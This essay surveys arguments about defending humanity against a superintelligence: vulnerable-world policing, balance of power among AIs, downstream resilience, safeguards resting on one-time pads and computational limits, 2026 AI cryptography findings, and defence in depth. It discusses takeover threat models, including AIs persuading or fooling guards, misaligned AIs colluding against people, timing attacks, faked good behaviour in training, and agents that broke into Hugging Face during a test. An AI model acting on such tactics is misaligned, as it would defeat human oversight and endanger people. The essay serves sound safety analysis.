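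Bostrom's main example is a world in which nuclear weapons are easy to make. The first real ones cost the United States more than $20 billion in 2023 dollars, but nobody could have known beforehand that physics would make them so expensive. Nielsen adds an imaginary planet with a carbon dioxide atmosphere and deserts of magnesium sand. Its inhabitants have never seen a fire. They discover only after learning a good deal of chemistry that an intense spark and a little oxygen could set the whole surface alight, and from then on any of them could do it.

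If the hypothesis is true, the obvious solution is to change the condition through far more effective policing and some form of global government. Bostrom illustrated the policing with a "freedom tag" that everyone would wear, which would constantly upload video and sound for machines to interpret. He treated the hypothesis as an open question, though he thought it unreasonable to be confident that it was false.

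Buterin replies that no single power can run such a system worldwide, and that a powerful AI could subvert central defences and use them to attack. The second point is especially strong in this debate, because a system built to control every person on Earth would be very useful to an AI trying to do the same.

Nielsen's notes also give a reason to think that hardening could work. Whether a discovery is dangerous depends on the state of the world as well as on the laws of physics. The same molecule may or may not cause a pandemic, depending on how well people's immune systems respond to it. So people can reduce the danger of some discoveries without preventing them. But they can do this only if they anticipate the danger or already have a protection that happens to work against it.

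Superintelligence fits Bostrom's hypothesis in two ways. It could be the dangerous discovery itself, and it could make many further discoveries faster than people could prepare for them. Hardening addresses the further discoveries but does little to stop somebody from building a superintelligence.

### One superintelligence among many

In *Six Thoughts On AI Safety* (Barak, 2025), Boaz Barak, a Harvard computer scientist who also works at OpenAI, rejects the vulnerable world hypothesis and argues that humanity can survive an unaligned superintelligence. He compares such a system to North Korea, which has an estimated 50 or more nuclear bombs. With its present weapons, North Korea might have ruled the world 200 years ago, but today it is poor and isolated because other states are far stronger. Barak concludes that the damage an unaligned agent can do depends on its power relative to everyone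 else's.

Barak measures intelligence, roughly, in computing power, which is divided among attackers, defenders and ordinary business. Order holds as long as defenders have a large enough advantage over attackers, as police and armies have today over criminals and terrorists. The advantage they need depends on how much each side gets from a unit of computing power. If attackers got five times as much per unit, defenders would need more than five times as many units. Barak accepts that AI could change this ratio, but only within limits. He also expects very large attacks to be disproportionately difficult, which would make it extremely hard to kill everyone.

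Barak adds that a lack of intelligence may not be what holds attackers back. He thinks many famous surprise attacks, including Pearl Harbor, would not have happened if the attackers had foreseen the results. This is a reason to expect a superintelligence to launch fewer foolish attacks, but also to fail less often.

The North Korean example also shows the limits of a balance of power. Much stronger countries have contained North Korea for decades but haven't managed to disarm it. People might likewise have to live alongside a misaligned superintelligence and hope that the balance never shifts.

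Barak agrees with Yudkowsky that people would have no hope against a hostile superintelligence that had no rivals. They disagree about whether it would have rivals and whether those rivals would be on our side. Barak thinks that aligned systems, if they stay ahead, will discover each dangerous technology first and give people time to prepare. He also thinks Covid showed that governments can act quickly and impose harsh measures when they have to. Buterin, by contrast, blames compulsory distancing and vaccination during Covid for a political backlash that may last decades, and he wants defences that work without compulsion.

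### Defences outside the model

The computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor recommend much the same policy as Buterin but have a very different view of AI. Their 2025 essay *AI as Normal Technology*, published by the Knight First Amendment Institute, argues that AI will change society about as gradually as electricity did, with people still in control. They think the main defences belong "downstream", in the places where an attack would do its harm.

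Narayanan and Kapoor give the example of phishing, in which a criminal sends a convincing email to steal someone's password. A request for a persuasive email looks the same to a model whether it comes from a marketer or a thief, so training the model to refuse would either block honest users or miss dishonest ones. Email filters, browser warnings and secure operating systems work no matter who wrote the message or what tool they used. Narayanan and Kapoor say that these defences, along with stronger infrastructure, would also protect people against a misaligned AI.

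They want policymakers to concentrate on resilience, which they take to mean a society's capacity to deal with harm, including by preparing before it happens. They sort the measures into four groups:

- protecting the foundations of democracy, such as a free press
- building up expertise, research and transparency, so that other measures can work
- early-warning systems, defences against known risks, and protection for whistleblowers
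- promoting competition, open release of AI models and a variety of regulators

They expect the first three groups to help no matter what happens with AI. They acknowledge that the fourth could make a superintelligence harder to control, but recommend pursuing it cautiously and staying ready to change course.

They oppose attempts to limit who can get powerful AI, which they call nonproliferation. The knowledge needed to build it is already widespread and the cost keeps falling, so enforcement would have to become more and more severe. Nonproliferation would also leave everyone relying on a few models, so a flaw in one of them would be widespread, much as computer worms could spread widely in the 2000s because so many machines ran Windows.

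This is a good case for resilience against human criminals, but it shows less about superintelligence, because Narayanan and Kapoor regard catastrophic misalignment as speculative. They expect a system that misbehaves to fail in low-stakes uses long before anyone trusts it with important decisions. The loss-of-control incidents of 2026 are some evidence against that expectation, since OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face during a test. In *The AI-as-Normal-Technology view of loss-of-control incidents*, Kapoor and Narayanan (2026) place themselves between the cybersecurity experts and the AI safety researchers, many of whom saw the incidents as a crisis for alignment.

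They still put resilience first, but they now state the limits of their view more openly. *Do AI Risks Require Extraordinary Government Intervention?* (2026) argues that governments can improve resilience without drastic steps such as restricting what companies release, and discusses why they have been reluctant to pay for it. Stephen Downes, a blogger who disagrees with the essay, lists its three objections to drastic steps: they restrict people because of harms that haven't happened, they limit the freedom of people who aren't directly responsible, and they bypass normal government. In *What will be left for us to work on?*, a talk that July, Narayanan (2026) said the framework holds unless the trend breaks, for example because AI starts to improve itself. In *The missing quadrant in responses to AI*, Kapoor, Bommasani and Narayanan (2026) announced STABL, a research organisation that will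 study self-improvement among other things. They call resilience the most neglected defence and say it "must become central".

*AI As Profoundly Abnormal Technology*, from Kokotajlo's AI Futures Project, rejects much of the framework, including the claims that advanced AI will spread slowly and that people can rely on controlling an AI without aligning it. If the second claim is wrong, downstream defences would still stop criminals but might fail against the AI itself.

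### What a better planner would do

Supporters of hardening propose defensive measures that range from very narrow to very broad. Air filters and a scam-checking app, for example, differ in how much their designers need to know about the attack.

| Measure | What it helps against | What it leaves open |
|---|---|---|
| A test for one virus, or a filter for phishing | One route, in a known form | Every other route |
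| Clean indoor air | Most airborne diseases, including new ones | Everything outside biology |
| Software with proven security | Most hacking of the systems that use it | Deceived or coerced staff |
| Local supplies of food, power and communications | The after-effects of almost any attack | The attacker, who is still there |
| Several AI developers at a similar level | Many attacks by one AI | AIs that are all misaligned |

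In the discussion under Kokotajlo's *Vitalik's Response to AI 2027* (2025), the AI safety researcher Abram Demski objects that Buterin takes the scenario's tools one at a time and shows that each might fail. Human writers chose those tools, and Demski thinks a real superintelligence would probably find a better method than any plan we can come up with. This is the chess argument again, and it is strongest against the narrow measures at the top of the table.

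This problem affects broad defenses less. Nearly any attack has to work through people's bodies, computers or minds, so strong protection for all three would hinder even plans that nobody has imagined. But these categories are enormous, and clean air or secure software covers only part of one. Local supplies would help after almost any disaster, foreseen or not, but they only keep people alive, so they protect better against extinction than against loss of control.

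Demski also points out that in the scenario, the best AIs all belong to one coalition and would be building the defences, so they could leave out whichever defence mattered. This objection applies equally to broad and narrow measures, as long as AI builds them. It doesn't apply to a filter that people install before any AI is capable of planning a takeover, which is a reason to start early.

Buterin's and Barak's arguments both depend on there being several AIs at a similar level, some of them on humanity's side. Demski doubts that hundreds of companies would be enough, because they would all train their models with similar methods and data, so the models might share the same faults. Lukas Finnveden, another researcher in the discussion, adds that several misaligned superintelligences could join forces against humanity and divide the gains. In Barak's terms, computing power counts for the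 defenders only if it runs AIs that would defend us. That could be most of the world's computing power or almost none, however many companies there are.

### Stopping a threat at its source

Kokotajlo accepts more of Buterin's case than Demski does. He agrees that a friendly AI and the company behind it, if they existed, could foil any particular strategy through careful preparation, including the use of biological weapons. He also agrees that relying on one dominant AI is dangerous, and that defences have a better chance if superintelligence takes longer to arrive. But he expects that by the time of the attack, power will be too concentrated and any friendly AI will be too far behind. He also notes that nobody in the scenario learns how to make an AI loyal to anyone, so the personal AI advisers that Buterin wants would not exist.

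He thinks he may disagree with only one of Buterin's policy conclusions, the preference for armouring sheep. He would also prefer to armour them, but sometimes it isn't feasible. Societies deal with murder mainly by catching murderers, because they can't put everyone in body armour. He sees superintelligence as the same kind of problem. In his view, weaker AIs could be misaligned without causing disaster, but the most powerful AIs at any time must be aligned.

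This objection is mainly about cost, so it applies most to broad measures, which have to protect everyone everywhere. A narrow measure such as screening orders for synthetic DNA involves only a few companies. The comparison with murder also fits some threats better than others. Cities got rid of cholera, for example, by cleaning everyone's water, which worked much better than hunting for carriers would have.

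The two cases also differ in a way that favours prevention. Police can catch murderers because the state is far stronger than any murderer, but nobody would be far stronger than a superintelligence already at large. To stop this threat at its source, people would have to align the AI before it became powerful, or not build it. Kokotajlo himself wants countries to govern the development of advanced AI together, and thinks this could work even if attackers generally have the advantage.

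He also invites Buterin to write a rival scenario that explains who builds the defences, when they do it, and how the misaligned AIs then fail. He predicts the attempt would expose problems. For example, it might be impossible to build tools for resisting persuasion before 2028, and by then the leading AI might already be undermining anyone who tried. The request is fair because Buterin shows that the defences are possible in principle but gives no timetable for them.

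### Who pays for defence

If defensive AI naturally stays ahead of harmful AI, Yudkowsky also asks in the same discussion, where is the AI that talks people out of delusions brought on by chatbots, and why did nobody build it before the problem appeared? He adds that even Covid didn't lead to massive investment in fast defences. These examples suggest that people tend to build defences late, and a first attack by a superintelligence might leave no time to catch up. They don't show that defences would fail if people had them.

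*Notes on Differential Technological Development* (Nielsen, 2024) explains that markets can produce safety quickly when customers can see the danger. After several crashes of the Comet, the first commercial jet airliner, other manufacturers quickly learned to make safer aircraft because passengers could refuse to fly. Markets work much less well when the harm is slow, hard to measure or spread over everybody. Protection against a catastrophe has this problem, because a company that makes the world slightly harder to attack can't charge everyone who benefits.

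Broad measures hold up best against an unpredictable opponent, but they are the hardest to fund. A bank will pay to secure its own computers, but it has little reason to pay for a city's food reserves. In *Notes on Vitalik Buterin's techno-optimism*, Nielsen (2023) admired Buterin's essay but noted that it didn't specify how markets would have to change.

Buterin gives a partial answer in his 2025 essay. Besides liability, he proposes "deep funding", in which human jurors judge which of two projects contributed more to some result. They judge only a small random sample of the pairs, and competing AI models fill in the rest. The system gives most weight to the models whose answers best match the jurors'. This might direct money to useful projects that attract little attention, but someone has to provide the money first.

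### Telling defence from offence

More fundamentally, Nielsen doubts whether people can tell which technologies are defensive. He has little difficulty classifying familiar ones, such as flame-retardant building materials, but finds new ones harder and gives five examples. A country's ability to strike back after a nuclear attack threatens mass killing, but its purpose is to deter the first strike. Ronald Reagan's planned missile shield looked purely defensive, but analysts warned that it might make the United States more willing to strike first, because it would have less to fear from retaliation. Brain–computer interfaces could help people keep up with AI or let someone else influence their thoughts. Vaccines can help an attacker who keeps them from the other side. Engineering the climate could reduce global warming or disrupt the rains that millions of farmers depend on. Nielsen found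 that well-informed people often disagreed about the same technology, with some calling it "obviously" defensive and others "obviously" offensive.

This hardly affects measures such as air filters and food stores, which are difficult to use in an attack. It is a bigger problem for technologies that people can use for almost anything, and AI is the clearest case. Narayanan and Kapoor want to make powerful AI widely available to defenders and concede that this could help a superintelligence escape control. Buterin thinks that opposing open models becomes riskier if safety depends on balance, but he doesn't want to speed up the most advanced AI just because its developers share it.

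Nielsen doesn't reject favouring defence, but he wants independent and repeated checks on what counts as defensive. He also thinks imperfect bans are worth having, just as locks are worth having although they won't stop a determined burglar. His best evidence that what counts as defensive can change is Bostrom's 2002 paper, which introduced the idea of speeding up protective technologies and slowing down dangerous ones. Bostrom listed superintelligence among the technologies most worth promoting, because it could help against the dangerous ones. Nielsen suspects that few people would agree today, although he finds it at least plausible that defenders will need superintelligence.

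## The argument for safeguards based on physical and mathematical limits

Most defences get weaker as the attacker gets cleverer, but a few may not. However intelligent a machine is, it can't send a signal faster than light or deduce a number it has no information about. In *Can Humans Devise Practical Safeguards That Are Reliable Against an Artificial Superintelligent Agent?*, Vermeer and Heitzenrater (2025), two researchers at the US research organisation RAND, hypothesise that safeguards based on limits like these are feasible. Defenders who relied on a real limit wouldn't need to foresee the attacker's moves, because every move would have to obey it.

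Vermeer and Heitzenrater hope to make attacks slower, require more resources and be more likely to be noticed, so that people have time to respond. They don't claim that any defence would be perfect, so the theorem of Alfonseca and colleagues, which is about perfect containment, doesn't rule out their approach.

### Raising the attacker's abilities step by step

The proposal uses four components that security engineers already work with:

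- Primitives are the basic building blocks, which rest on physics or mathematics. A cipher is one, and so is a metal enclosure that blocks radio waves.
- Protocols define how the primitives work together, for example who sends what to whom and in what order.
- Practices are the real-world rules that keep a protocol usable, such as who may hold a key and where they keep it.
- Threat models describe exactly what the attacker can do.

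A system is secure only relative to a threat model. A bicycle lock may be secure against a thief with bare hands but not against one with a power tool. For a superintelligence, the attacker's abilities are the hardest part of the threat model to specify, because nobody knows what it could do. Vermeer and Heitzenrater therefore assume greater and greater abilities and ask which safeguards would still hold.

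In their example, Alice wants to send Bob a message and an AI called AIvan tries to read it. AIvan begins with fairly ordinary abilities, such as finding keys stored on a computer, and ends up inventing new physics. Alice and Bob respond by adding layers of protection. They move their keys offline, shield their equipment from radio eavesdropping, and adopt post-quantum algorithms, which are ciphers meant to withstand quantum computers. Finally, they use a one-time pad, an old kind of cipher, with a truly random key. Each layer makes AIvan use more time, computing power or energy, and gives people another chance to catch it.

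The example is about keeping one message secret, a small part of what defenders need. It suits the argument well because the mathematics is strongest for secrecy. Mathematicians have proved some of the limits that the layers rest on, physicists have good evidence for others, and some are only conjectures that nobody has managed to refute.

### A cipher that intelligence can't break

Suppose Alice wants to send Bob the digit 7. When they last met, they agreed on a secret random digit, 5. Alice adds 7 and 5 to get 12 and sends only the last digit, 2. Bob subtracts 5 from 2, adds 10 because the result is negative, and gets 7.

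AIvan sees only the 2. If the message was 7, the key must have been 5. If the message was 0, the key was 2, and if it was 9, the key was 3. Each possible message fits exactly one key, and all ten keys were equally likely, so the chance of seeing a 2 is one in ten whatever the message was. AIvan therefore learns nothing about the message from the 2. It could try every key instantly, but it would get all ten digits and have no reason to prefer any of them.

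Claude Shannon, the founder of information theory, proved in the 1940s that this works for messages of any length, provided the key is truly random, at least as long as the message, known only to Alice and Bob, and never reused. If Alice later sends a 3 with the same key, AIvan sees an 8. Counting up from 2 to 8 takes six steps, as does counting up from 7 to 3 (with 0 following 9), because the key cancels out. AIvan therefore learns the difference between the two messages. Soviet agencies made this mistake during the Second World War by issuing duplicate pages of key, and American codebreakers went on to read part of their traffic.

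The proof is as solid as any in mathematics, but it covers only the arithmetic. Physicists and engineers have to check that a particular device produces true randomness, and Bob has to keep his key safe. The pad is also very inconvenient, because Alice and Bob need to safely exchange a key as long as all the messages they will ever send. A government can send a courier to an embassy with a box of random numbers, but an online shop can't do this for every customer. Nearly all security on the internet therefore uses short keys, which provide weaker guarantees.

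### Limits on prediction

In *Superintelligence Is Not Omniscience*, Heninger and Johnson (2023) look for things that no machine could predict, regardless of its knowledge or speed. They rely mainly on chaos theory. In a chaotic system, a small uncertainty grows exponentially until it makes the prediction useless. Weather forecasts, for example, are fairly good for a few days, but after about ten days the simulations are less accurate than a guess from historical averages for the same place.

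Better instruments extend a forecast only modestly when its error grows exponentially. If the error doubles every day, measuring the starting conditions 1,000 times more precisely adds about ten days, and measuring them a million times more precisely adds about twenty. Quantum uncertainty also limits how precise those measurements can be, so better instruments cannot extend the forecast indefinitely.

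Chaos might also make people hard to predict. Single neurons and small networks of them can behave chaotically, though researchers don't know whether the brain as a whole does. Heninger and Johnson think that if some human behaviour is inherently unpredictable, a superintelligence would find it harder to control a person precisely over the long term.

I would be natural to conclude that long and delicate plans would fail, but an attacker can often do without a long forecast.

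A salesman can't predict a customer's next sentence, but can still influence the customer by listening and adjusting. In *Complexity no Bar to AI*, the essayist Gwern Branwen quotes a remark attributed to the mathematician John von Neumann that we will predict the stable processes and control the unstable ones. Chaotic systems can also have predictable averages, as the weather does, and a superintelligence might find patterns that people have missed.

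Several commenters on the online post *10 quick takes about AGI* doubt that even a superintelligence could perfect a radically new technology at the first attempt. Another replies that it wouldn't have to, since it could run more trials and would need far fewer than people do. The post's author thinks such trials could be quick or cheap, which is probably right. But trials still take some time and materials, and somebody may notice them. Limits on prediction could therefore provide some of the delay and detection that Vermeer and Heitzenrater want.

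### Problems that only seem hard

Anyone can multiply 101 by 103 and get 10,403. Finding the two factors of 10,403 takes longer, and when the factors have hundreds of digits, no publicly known method can do it on an ordinary computer in a reasonable time. RSA, one of the most widely used ciphers, depends on this difference, although nobody has proved that a fast factoring method doesn't exist.

Much of modern cryptography rests on bets of this kind. The largest open question behind them is whether P equals NP, or roughly, whether every problem whose answers are quick to check is also quick to solve. *Uneasy Lies the Head that Wears the Crown* (2026), a post by the computer scientist Lance Fortnow on the blog Computational Complexity, gives the example of finding 300 Facebook users who are all friends with one another. Checking a proposed group is easy, but nobody knows how to find such a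 group significantly faster than by trying them all. If P equals NP and the algorithms are fast enough to use in practice, most ciphers with short keys would fail. Even a proof that P and NP differ wouldn't establish that any particular cipher is safe, because it would show only that some cases of some problems are hard.

Fortnow doesn't expect AI to settle the question soon. But AI overturned a related belief in October 2026, and by December it had exposed weaknesses in cryptography that people were using.

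### What fell in 2026 and what still stands

The October result concerned 3-SAT, the problem of deciding whether any assignment of true or false to a set of variables satisfies every condition in a list. Each condition allows three ways to satisfy it, such as "A is true, or B is false, or C is true". With *n* variables there are 2^n possible assignments, so each extra variable doubles the number to try.

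Cleverer methods can do better, and in 1999 Russell Impagliazzo and Mohan Paturi conjectured a limit on how much better, called the Exponential Time Hypothesis. It held that for some fixed number *c* above zero, every method needs about 2^(cn) steps. If *c* were 0.1, for example, every ten extra variables would double the work. OpenAI's AI found a method that beats this limit for every possible *c*. With this method, the number of extra variables needed to double the work grows without limit as the puzzles get larger. As Fortnow explains in *The Exponential Time Refutation* (2026), this also refutes a stronger version of the hypothesis. Anthropic's *A 2^o(n) Time Algorithm for 3-SAT* (2026) gives a separate refutation, whose core an internal Claude model found on 16 October with no human input.

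The refutation did not break any ciphers. The new method does not help solve many other hard problems, such as finding the shortest route through a list of cities, and P versus NP remains open. Researchers had used the hypothesis to derive many other claims about hardness. Those claims have lost their support but may still be true.

The method also has no practical use. Szeider (2026) calculates in *OpenAI's claimed refutation of ETH* that even the better version of OpenAI's algorithm just tries every assignment unless the puzzle has at least 2^131071 variables and clauses. The observable universe contains roughly 2^266 atoms, so nobody could write such a puzzle down. Fortnow (2026) predicts in *Another Step Towards Optiland* that no version of the algorithm will beat the standard method that working programs use.

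The next result came closer to real ciphers. On 30 November Anthropic published quantum algorithms for problems about lattices, which are regular grids of points in many dimensions. The main US post-quantum standards, ML-KEM and ML-DSA, rely on lattices with extra structure that makes them efficient. The Cryptography Incident Review Group's *Initial Assessment of Anthropic's Findings on Lattice Cryptography* (2026) found that if engineers scaled the standards up in a certain way, security against quantum computers would grow much more slowly than people had believed. At the sizes people use, the new attack would need far more than 2^1000 quantum operations, making it far worse than the old attacks, which were already hopeless.

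The cryptographers mention other recent attacks on structured lattices that do build on the refutation of the Exponential Time Hypothesis, but these run only slightly faster than exponential time. In *Answering your questions about Anthropic's lattice cryptography results*, Ryan (2026) advises people who already use the standards to do nothing for now, because a hurried change is riskier than the attack.

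On 5 December, Anthropic and OpenAI (2026) announced that their researchers, while testing unreleased models, had separately found weaknesses in some of the cryptography that protects the internet. The weaknesses, which are unrelated to the lattice papers, are in the underlying mathematics and have always been there. The companies say that the weaknesses pose no immediate threat to the public and don't affect the US post-quantum standards, which use different mathematics.

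Neither company named the algorithms or published its methods. Martin (2026) reports in *UK cyber agency confirms new encryption threat, separate from Anthropic research* that a British official confirmed the discovery is new and valid but wouldn't say whether an attack would need a quantum computer. Matthew Prince, who runs the internet company Cloudflare and had been briefed, told people to assume that the warning covers anything using RSA or elliptic curves, another common family of ciphers. His advice is about what to replace and doesn't establish that either has been broken.

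These events show that conjectured limits are much less secure than proved ones. AI systems well short of superintelligence helped find weaknesses that human experts had missed when they studied the same mathematics. No such discovery could threaten the one-time pad, because its ciphertext contains no pattern to find.

Vermeer and Heitzenrater's scheme allows for this. Alice and Bob rely on more than one layer, and their steps already include moving to post-quantum algorithms. The cryptographers who assessed the lattice papers similarly recommend systems that combine ciphers with different mathematical foundations and let engineers replace one quickly. If each of two ciphers had a 10% chance of being broken in the next decade, and the chances were independent, the chance of both being broken would be only 1%. The real figure would be higher, because an AI good enough at mathematics to break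 one may also break the other.

But the defenders were lucky that Anthropic and OpenAI made the discovery, because both companies told the US government and held back the details. A hostile AI would have told nobody. Even with the warning, the two companies don't expect to finish moving their own systems until the first half of 2027.

Defenders are also unlikely to detect an attacker who has broken a cipher. The attacker can copy encrypted messages and decrypt them later on its own computers, without touching the sender's or the receiver's. *NSA Post-Quantum Cryptography Advisory* (Tsai, 2026) quotes an advisory in which the US National Security Agency warned that adversaries are already collecting encrypted information for this purpose. To read a message that Alice protected with a one-time pad, AIvan would have to obtain the key or the unencrypted message at one end, and people can guard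 both.

### People and equipment fail first

A common objection to this approach is that attackers, even human ones, rarely need to beat the mathematics. The Stuxnet program, which damaged Iranian centrifuges around 2010, reached computers that had no connection to the internet. According to documents that Edward Snowden leaked in 2013, National Security Agency staff intercepted computers in the post, tapped private cables between data centres and obtained keys through legal orders. Branwen concludes from such cases that the exact difficulty of factoring is often among the least important influences on a system's security. Flaws in the software around a cipher, which AI now finds in large numbers, matter more.

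An AI that can persuade people is a serious problem for safeguards such as offline storage and radio shielding. By the laws of physics, a perfect metal enclosure blocks radio waves, but someone could still open the door. Vermeer and Heitzenrater call people "side channels", meaning ways around a protocol. They respond that persuasion is uncertain and an AI that tries it risks exposure, and that defenders can require several people to act together.

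Suppose an AI has a 20% chance of persuading any one guard, and five guards must all agree before a door opens. If the guards decide independently, the AI succeeds about once in 3,000 attempts, and in every failed attempt at least one guard has refused and can raise the alarm. But a forged order or a faked emergency that convinces one guard may convince all five, and in the worst case the chance goes back up to 20%. Guards would be harder to fool together if they had different training, worked in different places, and heard about the request from different sources.

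Defenders can also divide a secret so that no single person can give it away. In the earlier example, one guard could hold the random 5 and another the 2. Together they can recover the 7, but each digit alone reveals nothing about it, for the same reason that the pad works. This guarantees that the AI needs both digits, though both guards could still cooperate with it.

These measures are practical for a few very dangerous things, such as nuclear weapons or collections of deadly germs, but it is hard to see how they could cover everything an AI might turn against people. Nobody can put five guards around every water pump and every car with an internet connection, and hospitals and power companies need to act quickly. Vermeer and Heitzenrater's method also requires people to keep revising their threat models as AI improves. If takeoff were fast, they might still be working on one revision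 when they needed the next.

### Hard problems don't make an AI weak

Some writers argue that computational limits will keep AI itself from becoming very powerful. Branwen discusses a version of this argument by the technologist Ramez Naam. If the difficulty of designing a mind grows with the square of its intelligence, an AI twice as intelligent as the whole team that built it could design a new one only 70% as intelligent as itself, and self-improvement would stall.

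Branwen thinks nearly every premise of such arguments is doubtful or false. For example, Naam's calculation assumes a fixed amount of computing power, but an AI could acquire more. Results about hard problems usually concern exact answers in the worst case, which people rarely need. Finding the shortest route through a list of cities is a hard problem, yet by 2007 researchers had found a route through 1,904,711 cities that was within 0.05% of the shortest possible length. Chess and Go are also hard in this technical sense, but computers beat people at both. An AI bound by the same limits as people could still defeat them if its shortcuts were better. Fortnow now struggles to think of practical tasks, apart from breaking codes, that would still need P to equal NP.

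Codes are an exception because breaking them requires an exact answer. A delivery company is happy with a route that is 0.05% too long, but decrypting a message with a slightly wrong key produces nonsense. The defender also chooses the problem, and can pick one at random from a family in which typical cases seem to be hard. So Branwen's argument refutes the idea that complexity makes AI harmless, but leaves open the possibility that a superintelligence couldn't break particular codes.

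*10 quick takes about AGI* argues that such ciphers probably exist but probably don't matter, because an AI that could take apart people and their computers wouldn't need their passwords. This is persuasive about passwords in general, since keeping information secret doesn't stop a virus or supply a city with food. It is less persuasive where an AI would first need someone's permission to get dangerous equipment.

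One such place is plans for slowing AI down, such as Buterin's proposal for AI chips that need a newly signed permission every week. A one-time pad can't authenticate these permissions, because the chip has to check the signature without containing the secret that the signers use to make it. Otherwise, anyone who opened a chip could sign permissions too. The scheme would rest on conjectures of the kind that AI began to overturn in 2026, and its designers would need a safe way to replace the signatures on millions of chips if one of those it relied on proved false.

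## The argument for doing both

A cipher can have a hidden flaw and a government can break a treaty, so it seems unwise to rely on either alone. Some researchers would rather have several protections in a row, so that a disaster has to get past all of them. Cotton-Barratt, Daniel and Sandberg (2020), in *Defence in Depth Against Human Extinction*, apply this idea to extinction risks of every kind, including asteroids and nuclear war. They divide humanity's protection into three layers:

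- Prevention stops a catastrophe from starting.
- Response stops a catastrophe that has started from becoming global.
- Resilience keeps some people alive after a global catastrophe and able to rebuild.

Prevention in this sense includes both stopping the development of superintelligence and aligning an AI so that it never attacks. Air filters and early warning are mainly for response, and shelters and food stores are mainly for resilience, though one measure can help at several stages.

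One of their examples is an AI that unexpectedly learns to improve itself and kills people to stop them from interfering with its goals. It gets past prevention because nobody foresaw the danger. It gets past response because its power grows in one large jump, which leaves people few chances to step in. And it gets past resilience because it looks for survivors. Shelters are less useful against a hostile AI than against an asteroid, because the AI might find out where people plan to shelter.

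The three layers also protect only against extinction, and not against a permanent loss of control.

### Choosing what to strengthen

Cotton-Barratt and colleagues write the probability of extinction from a given risk as *p* = *c* × *g* × *e*. Here *c* is the chance that the risk causes a catastrophe, *g* is the chance that this catastrophe becomes global, and *e* is the chance that a global catastrophe leads to extinction. The same arithmetic works for stages that fit superintelligence better. With invented numbers:

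risk = chance that someone builds it × chance that it attacks × chance that the attack succeeds

risk = 0.5 × 0.4 × 0.5 = 0.10

Treaties mainly lower the chance that superintelligent AI is built, alignment research the chance that it attacks, and hardening the chance that an attack succeeds. Halving any one of these cuts the overall risk from 0.1 to 0.05, so the best investment is in whichever is cheapest to halve. Cuts should be compared as proportions because equal cuts in percentage points can reduce the risk by different amounts. Lowering the chance of building from 0.5 to 0.4 reduces the risk to 0.08, while lowering the chance of an attack from 0.4 to 0.3 reduces it to 0.075.

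A probability close to 100% is usually hard to halve. If a large asteroid hits the Earth, for example, the damage will almost certainly be global, so money is better spent on deflecting asteroids and securing food than on containing the damage.

People can therefore accept the same formula and want opposite policies. Someone who agrees with Yudkowsky and Soares might put the chance that an attack succeeds at 0.99, which makes the risk 0.198. A huge defence programme that lowered 0.99 to 0.9 would reduce the risk by only 9%, whereas lowering the chance that superintelligence is built from 0.5 to 0.4 would reduce it by 20%. For the same reason, someone who is 99% sure that a company will build superintelligence would favour defence. Someone who favours doing both has to believe that both probabilities can be kept well below one.

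The other reason to split money among the three factors is that the first improvements to each are usually the cheapest. Suppose the first billion dollars spent on a factor halves it, the second cuts what remains by a fifth, and the third by a tenth. Spending all three billion on one factor lowers the risk from 0.10 to 0.036, but spending one billion on each lowers it to 0.0125. Cotton-Barratt and colleagues concede that this argument works only for fairly large budgets, because a small one may run out before the cheapest improvements do. Barely 50 people work on verification, so that field probably still has cheap improvements left.

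### When one opponent faces every layer

The multiplication is correct only if each probability assumes that the earlier stages have happened. The third must be the chance of success given that a superintelligence exists and has decided to attack. For an asteroid this makes little difference, but an AI can choose when to attack. If an attack at a random time would have a 50% chance of success, but the AI waits until its chance is 90%, the risk is 0.5 × 0.4 × 0.9 = 0.18. But waiting also gives people longer to notice that something is wrong.

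Defences can also share a weakness. Suppose two defences each fail against 70% of attacks. If the failures are independent, an attack gets past both about 49% of the time, close to the 0.5 in the example. But if every AI that can beat the first defence can also beat the second, the second adds no protection, so attacks get past both 70% of the time and the overall risk rises to 0.14.

*AI Alignment Strategies from a Risk Perspective* (Dung and Mai, 2025) gives the example of ten safeguards that each fail 10% of the time. All ten would fail together once in ten billion times if their failures were independent, but 10% of the time if they always failed in the same circumstances.

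Dung and Mai then checked seven methods of aligning AI against seven conditions that might make them fail. In three of the methods, a model learns from feedback given by people, other AIs or a weaker model. These three are cheap and fit easily into how companies already train models, but they have almost all their weaknesses in common. For example, each might fail if the model had already learned to fake good behaviour, or if it became far more capable than its supervisor. Six of the seven methods might produce a model that behaves well in training and dangerously elsewhere. The two methods with the fewest weaknesses are also the hardest to get companies to adopt, because they are expensive or would probably produce less capable AI.

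The comparison is theoretical, and Dung and Mai call it exploratory, but it supports the rule that a mediocre safeguard can be worth more than a good one if it fails in different circumstances from the safeguards already in place. If a safeguard fails 10% of the time, adding another that fails in exactly the same cases leaves the overall failure rate at 10%, while adding one that fails 30% of the time, but independently, lowers it to 3%.

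Prevention and hardening go together well because they can fail for different reasons. A treaty might fail because a government cheats, and air filters might fail because too few people installed them. A superintelligence also can't undermine a treaty before the superintelligence is built, whereas any safeguard needed after that has to work against the superintelligence itself. Weaker AIs, or companies that want to build a superintelligence, might still undermine the treaty.

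The two approaches still share some weaknesses. *How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?* (Sienicki and Sienicki, 2026) points out that controlling AI and recovering from a disaster may depend on the same institutions and infrastructure. A government too disorganised to enforce a treaty may also neglect its food stores. Cotton-Barratt and colleagues therefore suggest working on conditions that weaken every layer of defence, such as bad global governance.

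### Safety that encourages risk

A rock climber is certain to fall sooner or later. When she is four feet up, she asks a bystander for chalk to improve her grip. With chalk she will climb higher, so she will fall further and may die instead of breaking a few bones. Cappelen, Dever and Hawthorne (2024), in *AI Safety*, argue that safety measures for AI may be like the chalk:

1. AI will at some point cause a serious disaster, which they take to mean at least 10,000 deaths.
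2. The more powerful AI is when this first happens, the worse we should expect the result to be.
3. Safety measures will probably delay the first disaster until AI is more powerful.
4. So safety measures will probably make things worse.

They present this as a puzzle and discuss three kinds of reply. Safety might improve faster than the danger grows, people might limit the damage from a disaster, or the delay might bring benefits that outweigh a worse first disaster. They think all three replies face serious problems. Every safeguard depends at some point on fallible people or equipment, and preventing all harm takes much more precision than causing harm.

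The argument depends mostly on its first premise. If somebody can talk the climber down, she doesn't have to fall, and chalk might help her descend. So the argument is a serious problem for people who treat defences as a reason to keep building more powerful AI, but a much smaller one for people who want both defences and a halt.

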